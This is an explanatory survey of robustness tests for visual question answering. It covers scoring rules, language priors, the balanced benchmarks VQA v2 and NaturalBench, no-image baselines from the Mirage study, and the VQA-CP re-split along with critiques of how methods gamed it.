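# Robustness tests for visual question answering: rephrased questions, shifted answer frequencies and altered images

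## What a visual question answering score measures

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer system receives an image and a question about it in everyday language, and returns an answer. Given a photograph of a pizza with eight slices and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", the system should return "8". That question is one of the examples in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the free-form version of the task. *VQA* also introduced a dataset of 204,721 photographs, with three questions per photograph and ten people's answers to each question. To get questions that need the picture, the researchers asked the question writers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with something any person could answer by looking at the picture.

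Researchers usually rank VQA systems by headline accuracy, which is a system's overall accuracy on the unaltered test items of a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers). Robustness tests alter those items, for example by rewording the question or changing the sharpness of the image, and compare the new results with the old ones. To interpret this comparison, readers need to know what earns a point and how many points a system can earn without using the image.

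The systems have changed a good deal since 2015. The best one in the original paper was a classifier. One neural network turned the photograph into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for the question. The system multiplied the two lists element by element and used the result to pick one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in its training data. Those 1,000 covered 82.67% of the answers people had given, and the system could not return any others. It learned which answers go with which questions from that dataset alone.

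*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the move from such purpose-built systems, each trained on a relatively small dataset, to general models trained on millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A visual encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors, and a connecting mechanism makes those vectors available to the language model, which writes its answer piece by piece. One VLM can be tested on dozens of benchmarks without separate training for each. It can also write "There are eight slices" where the old classifier could only have picked "8", which makes its answers harder to score.

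### Three ways to mark an answer

People disagree about what they see. Shown the same wall, some will write "white", others "tan" or "off-white". The original VQA benchmark therefore gives credit for agreement with the ten human answers:

accuracy = min(number of humans who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Under the basic formula, an answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten annotators gave it. The official scoring program leaves out each annotator in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains that this keeps machine scores consistent with human ones (a person's answer can only be checked against the other nine).

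Suppose two of the ten people answered "7" to the pizza question, and so did the system. Eight of the ten subsets leave out someone who gave a different answer, so both matches remain and the formula gives 2/3. The other two subsets leave out one of the matching people, and the formula gives 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.3 for one match, 0.9 for three, and 1 for four or more. A wrong count can therefore score 0.6 if two people happened to give it, and two different answers to the same question can both score 1. A score of 100% is not a realistic ceiling, since people who saw the image scored 83.30% against each other.

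Before comparing answers, the program lowercases them, converts number words to digits, and strips articles and most punctuation. It does not match synonyms, so "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers.

Exact match is a stricter metric that gives a system 1 if its answer is identical to the benchmark's reference text and 0 otherwise. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) lists it among the metrics for benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. For a VLM, the score partly measures whether the answer follows the expected format. If the reference answer is "8", then "There are eight slices" scores 0 unless somebody extracts the number first.

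The third method gives the system a list of lettered options and asks for a letter. This avoids the problem of scoring synonyms and long-winded answers, but random guessing among four options gets 25%. The options also limit the possible answers for a system that has not understood the picture. In the 2015 paper, the best system scored 57.75% when it had to produce an answer and 62.70% when it chose among 18 candidates for the same questions. Agrawal and colleagues had tried to make those lists hard by including the ten most popular answers in the dataset and guesses from people who had not seen the image.

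### Points that do not need the image

Those blind guesses were a sensible precaution, because many VQA questions have a usual answer. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) counted how often such answers were correct in the original dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture and rarely asked about things that were not there.

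A language prior is the tendency to give the answer that is usual for a question's wording, whatever the image shows. Benchmarks ordinarily reward this tendency because their builders split one collection of questions into a training part and a test part, so each answer is about as frequent in both. If "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the sport questions in training, a system that always answers "tennis" will score about 41% on the sport questions in the test without using the images. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that when a score goes up, nobody can tell whether the new system recognises more in the images or has memorised the answer frequencies better.

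The 2015 results show how much a model can score by memorising answer patterns. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%. Picking the most common answer for the question's opening words scored 37.54%, and a network that read the whole question but got no image scored 50.39%. This accuracy from the question alone is called the no-image baseline. Adding the image brought the same design to 57.75%, so the visual gain (headline accuracy minus the no-image baseline) was a little over seven points. People guessing without the image scored 40.81% on a sister split of the test set, almost ten points below the network without the image, presumably because it had learned the patterns of this dataset and they had not.

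In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public part of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, the model outscored every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

General VLMs have often not been trained on a benchmark's own training split, but they have learned priors from other text. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks without the visual input, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Some of that is luck, since a model that normally scores 75% on a four-option test would keep a third of its score by guessing at random. A high no-image baseline is also primarily evidence about the benchmark, because a model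 may still use the image, when it has one, to answer a question it could have guessed.

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when image and prior disagree, using 4,500 image-question pairs that show rare but possible scenes. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most VLMs answer 114. The researchers first asked the multiple-choice questions without the images, kept those the model got wrong, and then asked them again with the images. GPT-5.5 repeated its wrong answer on 26% of these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30%, and the open models on 30% to 72%.

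The items were designed to provoke this failure, so the 26% rate is a poor guide to how often it happens with ordinary photographs. The pattern of errors is more informative: GPT-5.5 got about 30% of the items wrong, and nearly nine in ten of those errors repeated the answer it gave without the image. If it had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, only about a third of its errors would have matched that answer. Some of the excess arises because that answer is usually also the most plausible wrong option. In the paper's overall figures, the rate falls with model size in nearly every model family, for example from 52% for the smallest InternVL3.5 model to 30% for the largest. This is evidence against the paper's conclusion that larger models are no better at resisting their priors, though the trend is less reliable within single categories of question.

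### What should happen to the answer

Robustness tests for VQA differ in how a good system should respond to the change. In many of them the answer should stay the same because the change is label-preserving, meaning that the original correct answer is still correct. One example is a rephrasing, which rewords the question without changing its meaning. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, cite a model that answered "yes" to "Is it safe to turn left?" and "no" to "Can one safely turn left?" A mild image perturbation is also label-preserving. For example, the pizza photograph still shows eight slices after it is shifted three pixels to the left.

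Deciding whether a change preserves the label takes judgement, and mistakes count against the model. If an image of a pizza is blurred enough, for example, nobody could count the slices. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, used rewordings written by people, had people check them, and discarded any whose plausible answer had changed. Agarwal and colleagues used software to erase objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, such as a person when the question was about the colour of a surfboard, and showed nearly 5,000 of the edited items to three people each. All three accepted the original answer for 91% of them, which is a good rate, but a changed prediction might be reasonable on up to 9% of items.

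In other tests, the correct answer should change. The simplest design pairs one question with two similar images that have different answers, such as a photograph showing eight slices and another showing seven. A system that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it must get at least one wrong. Goyal and colleagues built the balanced dataset VQA v2 on this idea. Such tests are needed alongside those where the answer should stay the same, because a system that answered "2" to everything would be perfectly stable under rewording and blur. Agarwal and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same three systems. Erasing an irrelevant object changed between 7% and 18% of the predictions. When they erased one of the objects to be counted, the prediction failed to drop by one in 78–81% of cases. Part of that failure is due to poor counting, since none of the three systems got even half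 of the original counting questions right.

Other tests leave each item unchanged but change how often each answer is correct. A difference in these frequencies between the training and test data is called an answer-distribution shift. Test designers can balance the answers, so that "no" is right as often as "yes" for questions beginning "Is there a". Reversing the frequencies makes a harsher test. In VQA-CP, the re-split dataset of Agrawal and colleagues, "white" is a common answer to "What color" questions in training, but "black" is the most common one in the test. Designers can also keep the test set and score the rare answers separately. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) illustrates this with roses. "Red" is the common answer for a rose, so a question about a blue rose goes into a separate group, where answering "red" because it is common earns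 no credit.

### How a steady score hides changed answers

When every altered item is paired with an original, reporting only the two accuracies can obscure how many results changed. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After rephrasing, 70 of its right answers become wrong and 65 of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.5%, although the result changed on 13.5% of the questions.

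The two accuracies put only loose limits on that number. A net loss of five could mean that five questions turned wrong and none turned right, or that all 200 wrong answers turned right while 205 right ones turned wrong. The half-point drop could therefore reflect between 5 and 405 changed results, not counting questions where the model replaced one wrong answer with another.

The flip rate is the share of altered items on which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original, so it includes changes that offset each other. Agarwal and colleagues observed such offsetting changes when they erased irrelevant objects from images. They kept only questions on which all ten human answers agreed, so each model answer was either right or wrong, with no partial credit.

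| System | Accuracy on originals | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM (no attention) | 60.21% | 7.44% | 6.93% | 3.53% | 17.89% |
| SAAA (attention-based) | 70.26% | 3.47% | 2.79% | 1.58% | 7.85% |
| SNMN (modular) | 66.04% | 2.85% | 2.55% | 1.12% | 6.52% |

Nearly 18% of the simplest system's predictions changed, but its losses and gains differ by 0.51 points. The systems also rank differently by flip rate than by accuracy. SAAA is four points more accurate than SNMN but changes its answers more often.

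The flips show that many predictions were close to switching, but not that the system had been relying on the erased object. Agarwal and colleagues argue that wrong answers should almost never turn right by accident. With 3,000 possible answers, a uniformly random disturbance would correct a wrong answer in about 0.013% of cases, and they observed 6.93%. But disturbances are not uniform over 3,000 answers. A system that gives "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability needs only a slight push to switch between them, and the traces left by the editing software might supply it.

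Unlike these older classifiers, many VLMs choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question about the same image on two runs. For such a model, a flip rate means little without a second run on the unaltered items for comparison.

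## Balanced image pairs: VQA v2 and NaturalBench

To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues looked for a partner photograph for every item in the original VQA dataset. They used an image-recognition network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, and took the 24 photographs whose lists were closest to the original's. They showed crowd workers these similar photographs with the question and its answer, and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?", for example, needs a photograph with a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph.

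The finished dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original. Of these, 443,000 are for training, 214,000 for validation (checks during development) and 453,000 for testing.

Balancing the answers only across the whole dataset would have left the language priors in place, though it would have been less work. Even if "yes" and "no" were equally common overall, a system could still do well by guessing from a question's opening words. In the original data, the answer was "yes" to 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" to 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing".

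### What balancing did to the scores

Goyal and colleagues tested three existing systems that use the image: the best classifier from the 2015 paper; HieCoAtt, which learns which parts of the image and question to weigh most heavily; and MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge. For comparison, they trained a network like the 2015 classifier on the questions alone.

| System | Trained and tested on old data | Trained on old, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced data |
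|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38% | 24.04% | 24.04% |
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| 2015 classifier | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.62% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09% | 50.31% | 54.57% |
| MCB | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

Without retraining, the three image-using systems lost between six and seven points on the balanced data. Goyal and colleagues took this as confirmation that the systems had been exploiting language priors. The balanced test may also be visually harder, since the new photographs resemble the old ones and the systems have to notice small differences, but that cannot explain why the question-only network, which never sees the photographs, lost 6.8 points too. The visual gain hardly changed (from 6.19 to 6.16 points for the 2015 classifier, and from 12.15 to 12.82 for MCB), so the image-using systems lost about as many points as they had been gaining from language priors.

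Training on balanced data made the systems use the image more. With a balanced training set of roughly the old size, the visual gain of all three rose by 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the full balanced set raised it further. The balanced data also widened the gap between systems that had scored similarly. On yes/no questions, MCB led HieCoAtt by 1.2 points when both were trained and tested on the old data, and by 5.6 points when both used the balanced data. MCB had the stronger image-recognition network, so the gap on the old questions probably understated a real difference in vision.

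Accuracy on whole pairs was much lower than overall accuracy. After training on balanced data, HieCoAtt answered correctly for both photographs in only 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5% with the old training data. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%. Its overall accuracy was still above 50% because VQA v2 scores each item separately, so a system that gives the same answer to both photographs can get half the marks on every pair.

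Some imbalance remained as well. Workers marked 22% of the questions "not possible" because none of the 24 candidate images was suitable. For example, it is hard to find a banana that isn't yellow, and the collection may have no photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes". For about 9% of questions, the most common answer from the ten new workers matched the old one. On the official test set, always answering "yes" still scored 61.20% on the yes/no questions. A question-only network scored 44.26% overall, which is 71% of MCB's 62.27%.

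### NaturalBench and the group score

*NaturalBench* (2024) adds a second question to each pair of photographs, and its main score credits a model only when all four answers are correct. Suppose one photograph shows a dog chasing a cat and the other shows a cat chasing a dog. The answer to "Is the dog chasing the cat?" is yes for the first photograph and no for the second, and the answers to "Is the cat chasing the dog?" are the reverse.

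The researchers collected most of NaturalBench automatically. They started from Flickr30K, a public collection of captioned photographs, and looked for pairs of photographs that CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a caption fits an image, matched to the wrong captions. People then discarded pairs where one caption fitted both photographs, which left about 1,200 pairs. Given only the two captions, ChatGPT wrote questions that should have different answers for the two photographs. Two annotators checked each question against each photograph, and the researchers kept an item only if both chose the correct answer. This check removed questions such as "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?", where the answer was "yes" for both photographs. Adding items from a second photograph collection brought the English part of the benchmark to 7,600 items, in 1,900 groups of four.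 Most are yes/no questions, and the rest offer two options.

NaturalBench reports three scores besides ordinary accuracy:

- Question accuracy gives a point when a model answers one question correctly for both photographs.
- Image accuracy gives a point when it answers both questions correctly for one photograph.
- Group accuracy gives a point only when all four answers are correct.

Random guessing gets all four yes/no answers in a group right 6.25% of the time (1 in 16). A system that ignores the photographs and always answers a given question the same way gets exactly two of the four right every time, so its accuracy is 50% but its group score is zero. The smallest version of BLIP-2 in the comparison had a group score of 2.1%, which is below random guessing.

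To check that text alone does not help, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers, without images, and tested it on the other half. It did no better than chance. Trained the same way on six popular benchmarks, GPT-3.5 did well and sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5, a small VLM trained on the same halves with the images. One of those benchmarks, MMStar, had already excluded questions that language models could answer without the images. But its answers were still unbalanced, and a model could learn that imbalance from the text alone. On questions about emotions, for example, "sad" was three times as likely to be correct as "happy".

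The first models tested scored far below people. GPT-4o completed 39.6% of the groups, 52.5 points below the human figure. The newest models in the paper's revised table are Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both from 2025. The gap for o3 was smaller, at 37.0 points. Stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are a poor guide to how the best current systems would do.

| | Accuracy | Question | Image | Group | Accuracy to the fourth power |
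|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 67.3% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 12.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% | 55.0% |

The last column, calculated from the first, shows what the group score would be if errors fell at random. On single answers o3 is only 11.4 points behind people, and most of the rest of the 37-point gap comes from requiring all four answers in a group to be correct. LLaVA-1.5 gets far fewer groups fully right than its accuracy would suggest, as one would expect from a model that repeats an answer across photographs, because nearly every group then contains an error. The two 2025 models show almost none of this shortfall, but they may still repeat some answers, since differences in difficulty between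 groups would normally push the group score above the random-error figure.

Many of the models also favoured particular answers, such as "yes" or option B. To measure how much this bias lowered their scores, the researchers shifted the threshold between the two answers separately for each group, so that the model had to give each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Some of the rise comes from the rule itself, since a random guesser who has to give each answer twice would get 1 group in 6 fully right instead of 1 in 16. Even so, GPT-4o's probabilities must often have moved in the right direction from one photograph to the other, but not far enough to change its answer. The correction needs all four items in a group, so it cannot be applied to a single photograph.

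NaturalBench items are also deliberately harder than everyday questions. The paper stresses that it targets no particular VQA model, but it selected photographs that CLIP confuses, and many of the VLMs it tested, including LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP to encode images. This may have lowered their scores. Later scores may instead be too high, since the items are public and researchers now train on them. For example, *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) trains eight open VLMs on 1,886 NaturalBench pairs, so it needs a decontaminated test set of 585 groups.

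### Accuracy with the images removed

Most benchmarks do not have balanced pairs, but researchers can still use the no-image baseline as a control. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues expressed it as a share of normal accuracy:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The 70–80% that the four frontier models kept is an average over six benchmarks. The average over the four models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, and was highest on the medical ones. Such figures are not entirely new, since the question-only network on VQA v2 reached 71% of the winning system's score. Guessing helps most on VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark of 430 yes/no questions, where random answers would be right about half the time.

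The paper also gives the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The table converts those counts to percentages.

| Accuracy with → without images (share kept) | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 43.8% (71%) | 65.5% → 43.9% (67%) | 76.0% → 47.9% (63%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% → 44.9% (71%) | 65.9% → 49.2% (75%) | 68.0% → 49.6% (73%) |
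| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% → 32.1% (47%) | 77.8% → 37.9% (49%) | 81.0% → 44.6% (55%) |

These counts do not entirely fit the paper's main text, where Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. By these counts, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain on MedXpertQA-MM was also larger than its score without images. Perhaps the counts come from a separate run.

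Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the three with images and the least accurate without them. It may have declined to answer more often when it had no image. A no-image baseline depends on how often a model tries to answer as well as on how well it guesses. A model that always replied that it had received no image would score zero on the baseline, so its visual gain would equal its accuracy with images, even if it could have guessed many of the answers. This affects any score that divides by visual gain, as one of the scores for damaged images does.

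Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, and the models confidently described what they "saw" more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas licence plate. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

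The wording of the prompt also changes the no-image baseline. In the main experiment, the prompts still referred to an image, and the researchers didn't tell the model that it was missing. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. They infer that the model works in two modes, and that the usual request to guess underestimates how much of a benchmark can be answered from text. The new instruction may instead have made the model more cautious. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on two benchmarks, which may mean that it had learned the patterns of those datasets or seen some of the items. No-image baselines are therefore hard to compare across studies unless each study gives its exact prompt and counts refusals separately.

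### Whether the models use the images they get

According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a press report on the mirage study, the images contributed only "the remaining 20 to 30 percent of overall performance". This doesn't follow from the experiment. Suppose a model gets 75 questions right with images and 55 of the same questions right without them. It might use the images for only the other 20, or it might use them for all 75 and still be able to guess 55 without them. Both cases give a mirage score of 73%. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

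Their own data contain good evidence that the models do use the images. To clean MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 university-level problems, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. With the images restored, the three models each answered between 67% and 73% of the remaining 428 questions correctly. The paper describes the questions as having four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right.

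The results were very different for MicroVQA, which has questions about microscope images. On the 240 questions left after cleaning, the three models scored between 15% and 23%, no better than random choice among five options. The images seem to have helped little, although the three models had already failed all of these questions, so the set will contain the hardest ones and any with a wrong reference answer. The cleaning also removes sound questions that a model happens to guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the 77% that the researchers removed from MicroVQA is not an estimate of how many were answerable from text.

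Other question sets depend on the image much more. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 points on the reference questions when the images were missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten domains and reports that images added between 1.2 and 77.3 points of accuracy, depending on the domain. It also suggests that a model can learn to ignore the image because training rewards the right answer. Where the question already predicts that answer, a model that ignores the image gets almost the same reward as one that uses it. More training data of the same kind will not change this, but balanced pairs should, because the question no longer predicts the answer. This is consistent with the rise in visual gain when Goyal and colleagues retrained older systems on VQA v2.

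*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal states of ten VLMs, layer by layer, with and without the images from six datasets. It divides the questions into those whose answer changed without the image and those whose answer stayed the same. In the early layers the two groups looked alike. From a certain layer on, around the 18th to 20th in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the image made a much larger difference to the first group. Part of this difference is built in, because the last layers produce the answer and the study sorted the questions by whether the answer changed. The result on VLind-Bench, a benchmark that requires visual reasoning, is more telling. The size of the difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's later layers had a rank correlation of 0.72 with whether its answer was correct, against 0.15 for the earlier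 layers.

### Usual answers as useful knowledge

One objection to all these tests is that they penalise useful knowledge of the usual answer. Long and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yellow" when asked for the colour of a green banana. Most bananas are yellow, so a system that knows this will make fewer mistakes in a kitchen than one that doesn't.

A system should rely less on the usual answer when the picture is clearer. Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are green, so the odds are 19 to 1 for yellow before the system sees the photograph. If the photograph is dark, and what it shows is three times as likely with a green banana as with a yellow one, the odds are still about 6 to 1 for yellow, so "yellow" is the sensible answer. If the photograph is sharp, and what it shows is a thousand times as likely with a green banana, the odds become about 50 to 1 for green.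 A good system should take into account that bananas are usually yellow and still answer "green" for the sharp photograph.

NaturalBench is fair by this standard. People answered 97.5% of its items correctly, so the photograph is enough to answer nearly all of them, and prior knowledge about bananas won't lower a model's score as long as its answers follow the photograph when the two conflict. The objection has more force against tests such as VQA-CP, which reverse the answer frequencies. It also applies when headline accuracy is used to estimate how many questions a system will get right in ordinary use. Anyone making that estimate should test the system on questions with ordinary answer frequencies, because a balanced test will usually give too low a figure.

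But much of what models exploit is not knowledge about the world. Most "Do you see a" questions had the answer "yes" because of the way people wrote them, and nothing about photographs makes option B more likely to be correct. The diagnoses that Gemini-3-Pro invented for missing medical images are also hard to defend as common sense. When Asadi and colleagues asked it 200 times about each of five kinds of nonexistent scan or picture, answers naming a disease clearly outnumbered normal findings, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the common answers. And a person who asks what colour a particular banana is can usually guess "yellow" without help.

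## Changed answer frequencies: VQA-CP and GQA-OOD

VQA v2 weakened the language priors, but models could still score points by relying on those that remained, because its answer frequencies are similar in the training and test parts. Agrawal and colleagues removed this advantage in VQA-CP, short for "VQA under Changing Priors". They sorted the existing questions into new training and test parts whose usual answers differ, without adding any questions or photographs. There are two versions, one made from the original VQA dataset and one from VQA v2. The figures below are for the VQA v2 version.

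### How VQA-CP re-splits the data

The researchers pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2, since the answers to its official test questions are not public. They then divided the pool as follows:

1. Assign every question to one of 65 types by its opening words, such as "What color is the" or "Is there a".
2. Group the questions that share both a type and a correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to one group if both answers are "white", and to two groups if the dog is black.
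3. Put one whole group into the test part. List the words in its question type and answer that the training part still lacks, and put the unassigned group that covers most of the listed words into the training part.
4. Repeat until the test part holds about a third of the data. Everything left over goes into the training part.

The third step keeps the test from covering things the system never had a chance to learn. Suppose the "What color is the" questions answered "white" go into the test. The "What color is" questions answered "white" contain the same words, so they are a good choice for the training part. A system can then learn what white looks like without learning that "white" is the usual answer to the wording in the test. In the finished split, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover nearly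 96% of the test answers.

The training part of VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 questions on 121,000 photographs, and the test part has 220,000 questions on 98,000 photographs. Both are drawn from VQA v2's training and validation parts, which together contain only about 123,000 photographs, so nearly all the test photographs must also occur in the training part, with other questions. The main difference is how common each answer is for a given question wording. For example, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "baseball" is the most common in the test.

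Because each group of questions goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, the most common training answer for a question type should never be correct in the test. A program that always gives that answer still scored 8.76%, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to disagreement among the human annotators.

### What the systems of the time lost

Each system in the table was trained and tested on VQA v2, and separately trained and tested on VQA-CP. The two training sets are almost the same size.

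| System | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.30 |
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.06 |
| 2015 classifier | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.88 |
| NMN (modular) | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.15 |
| SAN (attention-based) | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.06 |
| MCB (2016 challenge winner) | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.38 |

SAN lost the same number of points as the network that never sees the image, so its visual gain, meaning its lead over that network, was 9.01 points on both datasets. MCB's visual gain rose from 16.70 to 20.38 points. Both systems therefore lost mainly points that they had earned through the language prior. The 2015 classifier's visual gain, however, fell from 8.60 to 3.78 points.

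The effect is clearest on yes/no questions. MCB got 77.91% of them right on VQA v2 but 41.01% on VQA-CP. Failing to understand the images would only reduce accuracy to about 50%, the rate for random guessing. To score well below that, MCB must have been following answer patterns learned in training that were wrong for the test set. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, it lost only 11 points.

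These systems are all obsolete, but the pattern continued in newer models. In a 2022 comparison, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 49.6% for ALBEF, a model that learned from 14 million image-text pairs before training on VQA.

Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA, a system meant to do better. One component recognises things in the relevant part of the image, and another predicts from the question what kind of answer is needed, such as a colour. For a yes/no question, GVQA picks out the thing the question mentions and checks whether that thing was recognised in the image. GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP, against 24.96% for SAN, the system it was based on. Nearly all the improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. Accuracy on the questions with more varied answers rose by 0.4 points.

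### High scores without looking

An uneven gain like this can have a legitimate explanation. GVQA's, for example, may come from its separate procedure for yes/no questions. But there is also a much easier way to get one.

Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the yes/no questions of some type in training but 10% in the test. A system that always answers "yes" will fall from 90% accuracy to 10%. A system that reverses the training frequencies and always answers "no" will score 90% on the test without using the images. It will outscore a system that uses the images and answers 80% of the questions correctly.

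Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that research on VQA-CP had drifted towards this kind of success. (An out-of-distribution, or OOD, test uses data that differ statistically from the training data.) They called this drift an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They criticised three practices.

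Most methods used knowledge of how the dataset was built. Researchers knew that the answers depended on the question's opening words and that the common answers in training would be rare in the test, so they designed methods to push predictions away from those common answers. Some methods even used the question-type labels from which the split was made.

Almost all of them also tuned their systems on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. Someone who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best test score will tend to keep a setting that reverses the habit, even if nobody designed the method to do so.

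The last practice hid the loss of accuracy. To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers usually trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested that copy. In the example above, "yes" and "no" would each be right about half the time in the second copy's training data. The method would have little imbalance to reverse, so the second copy's accuracy would look normal. Testing the first copy on questions with the old answer frequencies would have shown an accuracy of 10%.

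### The deliberately foolish baselines

Teney and colleagues built several simple methods and tested them in the usual flawed way to show how much these practices could improve a method's results. They also held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set to measure how the methods performed when the answer frequencies had not changed.

One baseline ignores the image and picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to how often that answer appeared in training for the same question type. An inverted version makes the probability proportional to one divided by that count, so rare answers become likely. Another baseline uses BUTD, a standard system of the period that works from objects detected in the image, but excludes its top answer. For yes/no questions, this usually produces the opposite answer.

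Random-image regularisation is more like the serious methods. During training, BUTD sees each question twice, once with its own image and once with an image from another question. With the wrong image, it incurs a penalty for favouring the correct answer, since nothing in the picture supports that answer. A weight, λ, scales this penalty.

| Method | Kept-back questions | VQA-CP test | Yes/no (test) | Number (test) | Other (test) | Retrained on VQA v2 |
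|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 37.62% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 31.98% |
| Inverted random guessing | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| BUTD | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 59.93% |
| BUTD, top answer masked | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 31.84% |
| BUTD, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 59.22% |
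| BUTD, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 57.24% |

The best published results in their comparison were 72.78% accuracy on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions. Inverted random guessing beat both, with 83.25% and 49.30%. It was useless on the remaining questions, which have far too many possible answers for guessing to work.

If BUTD is right on 43% of the yes/no questions, reversing all its answers should give about 57%, well below the masked system's 82.44%. The rest presumably comes from choosing when to stop training. The researchers followed the second practice, which is common, and reported each method at the stage where its test score was highest. A system that reverses its answers does best at a stage where it follows the training habit closely.

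The last row illustrates the third. With λ = 12, the regularised system gained 16.6 points on the test and lost 10.5 on the kept-back questions. After retraining on VQA v2, it was 2.7 points behind BUTD, which a reader might consider a small loss.

The baselines show that a model can score highly without using the image, but they don't prove that every published method only reversed a habit learned in training. The harder "other" questions offer some evidence of real progress, with gains that are much smaller than the headline ones but harder to get by guessing. When Teney and colleagues compared methods trained only on these questions, random-image regularisation raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% but lowered accuracy on held-out questions by 2.25 points. A published method called unshuffling gained 4.73 points on the test set and lost 0.76 on the held-out questions.

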